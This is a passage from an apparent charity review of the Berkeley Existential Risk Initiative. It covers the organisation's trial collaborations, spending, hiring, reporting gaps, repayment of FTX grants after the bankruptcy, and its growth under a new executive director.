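That made BERI's trial collaborations more important, since they let it see how a group used its help before committing to a longer collaboration. BERI took on six trial groups in 2020, three years before it used the word "trial" in a public call. By December 2021 it had five main collaborations and ten on trial. Two of the five, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at Amherst, had started as trials.

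BERI's spending fell from about $3.5 million in 2019 to $2.8 million in 2020 and $2.3 million in 2021, even as it took on more partners, and it planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. BERI had ended most of its grant-making, which may explain part of the fall. At the end of 2021 it had about $2.4 million in cash and pledges, a little over a year's planned spending. Donors could restrict a gift to one collaboration, but the reviewer guessed that this would make almost no difference for small donors, presumably because BERI could shift its unrestricted money to the others.

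### What BERI says it has learned

BERI ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about its activities the following year. In January 2024 it also published a list of goals, to support its "commitment to transparency and accountability". Goals are a stricter test of a charity's performance than predictions, because a prediction of mediocre results can still be correct.

At the end of 2020, BERI planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2021. It spent about $2.3 million, 8% less. This suggests that Bernath had a realistic idea of how much work was coming, which is hard to predict when researchers can ask for something new at any time, but the totals don't show whether the money was well spent.

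BERI has been most explicit about its lessons on hiring. Its 2026 advertisement for a deputy director separates qualities that are "difficult to develop on the job" from skills that a new employee can learn. BERI put financial intuition, independent judgement and a deep commitment to reducing existential risk in the first group, and non-profit accounting, employment law and familiarity with the effective altruism movement in the second. Bernath had argued something similar on the EA Forum.

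BERI has also considered whether it could make hiring easier for other organisations. Cooper, who posts on the EA Forum as elizabethcooper, wrote that BERI had been discussing an application process that several organisations could share, but she didn't promise that it would happen. She thought a good application was hard enough to design for one employer, and a shared one would have to be useful to every organisation and fit the way each one worked.

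BERI reported on itself less often after January 2024. Its *Transparency* page listed annual reports and audited accounts for 2020 to 2023. When BERI last updated the donor list on that page, in July 2025, there was still no annual report for 2024, where BERI would naturally have said whether it had met its goals. The donor list is also incomplete, because BERI names only donors who have given explicit permission and combines the other donations into one total for each year.

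### One employee until 2023

Relying on a single core employee was the more obvious of two strains on BERI under Bernath. Until Cooper joined, a long illness or sudden resignation would have left the research groups, and the people BERI employed to work in them, with nobody in charge who knew the arrangements. There's no sign that either happened.

BERI said it spent a significant amount of time in 2023 on internal projects meant to give it a strong foundation for 2024. It didn't say what they were, but a charity run by one person for several years would probably have had a backlog of them. BERI also took on a record number of new collaborators that year, so the second employee helped it do more work as well as easing the load on the first.

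### The FTX money

The other strain came from a donor, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The team running the FTX Future Fund, which had launched that February, resigned the same day. Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, and a jury convicted him a year after the bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report on university researchers who never received promised money, and on others who were trying to repay their grants before anyone could order them to.

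According to its EA Forum entry, BERI had received $100,000 from the FTX Future Fund by July 2022. That was less than 1% of the roughly $17 million it had raised by then, so BERI could afford to lose the money. It was harder to decide whether to give it back, and in November 2022 Bernath asked the forum about returning FTX grants.

One commenter would have returned money made by immoral means, even if this meant cancelling the projects it paid for. But they didn't know how to tell whether BERI's share came from FTX's honest profits or its dishonest ones. They also doubted that the money would reach the people who had lost it, since it might go to the foundation or the donor instead. Another commenter thought the answer depended on timing, because once FTX's misconduct had caused its depositors real losses, anything it appeared to earn was morally owed to them, even if they didn't know about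 the losses yet.

The bankruptcy made this less of a free choice. Under US law, the people winding up a bankrupt company can sometimes recover, or "claw back", gifts it made while insolvent, because the company got nothing of value in return. This can happen even if the recipient did nothing wrong. A charity that had already spent its grant might therefore have to repay it out of other donors' money.

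On 12 February 2024, fifteen months after FTX collapsed, BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds following settlement proceedings. The total must have been at least $100,000, the amount BERI had received by July 2022. BERI shared the news on the EA Forum because many readers had received money from FTX and might also face clawbacks. The only commenter thought the decision was good both ethically and strategically.

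Other charities reached similar settlements. Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects, paid back $26.8 million. According to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate*, this was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Ventures Fund. Those handling the bankruptcy proposed that GiveWell and the New Ventures Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs, and GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024. Those handling the bankruptcy were evidently trying to get most of the money back from everyone, so BERI's full repayment is weaker evidence of its ethics than if it had volunteered the money in November 2022.

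### Cooper takes over

Cooper had succeeded Bernath as executive director by around the end of 2024. She had been deputy for about a year and a half, so she already knew the researchers and the accounts. This was probably the biggest benefit of hiring a second person.

BERI then grew much faster than it had under Bernath. In April 2026 it reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries, about three times the 37 university groups it had supported in January 2024. It also said it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants" in 2025, but did not make clear whether it had received or paid out this money. The sum is more than three times what BERI spent in 2021.

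Some of this growth came from a wider definition of the work. On an older version of its homepage, BERI called collaborating with university research groups its "primary focus". By 2026 it offered its services through both university collaborations and fiscally sponsored projects, and it listed policy work and educational initiatives alongside research. The 115 collaborations may therefore include projects that don't involve a university, which the count of 37 left out.

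Donors to a fiscally sponsored project give the money to BERI, which keeps a separate budget for the project, pays its staff and contractors, and ensures that the spending complies with charity law and the terms of each grant. BERI is responsible for how the project's money is spent, and a project that loses BERI's help may have nobody else to pay salaries and sign contracts, whereas a university group still has its university. The 2026 advertisement is therefore for someone who can learn about conflicts of interest, self-dealing and the rules on employing people in other countries, which matter little when the job is to buy equipment for a laboratory.

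Fiscal sponsorship could also solve a problem that one researcher raised in the 2022 survey, which was losing BERI's help after leaving an organisation. A project that BERI houses doesn't depend on its leader keeping a particular university job. BERI hasn't given this as its reason for expanding the service, and demand from new projects would explain the expansion just as well.

The growth has put BERI's small staff under pressure again. In April 2026 it announced its first blog post in nearly two years, *Coming Up for Air*, and said it was expanding its team to meet rising demand. Cooper was also looking for a deputy, as she had been in October 2024, which suggests that the earlier search hadn't produced a lasting one. This time BERI advertised for her "long-term successor", at a salary of $110,000 to $150,000, and expected the person to be able to run the charity independently within one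 to two years. It planned to hire several other people over the following twelve months.
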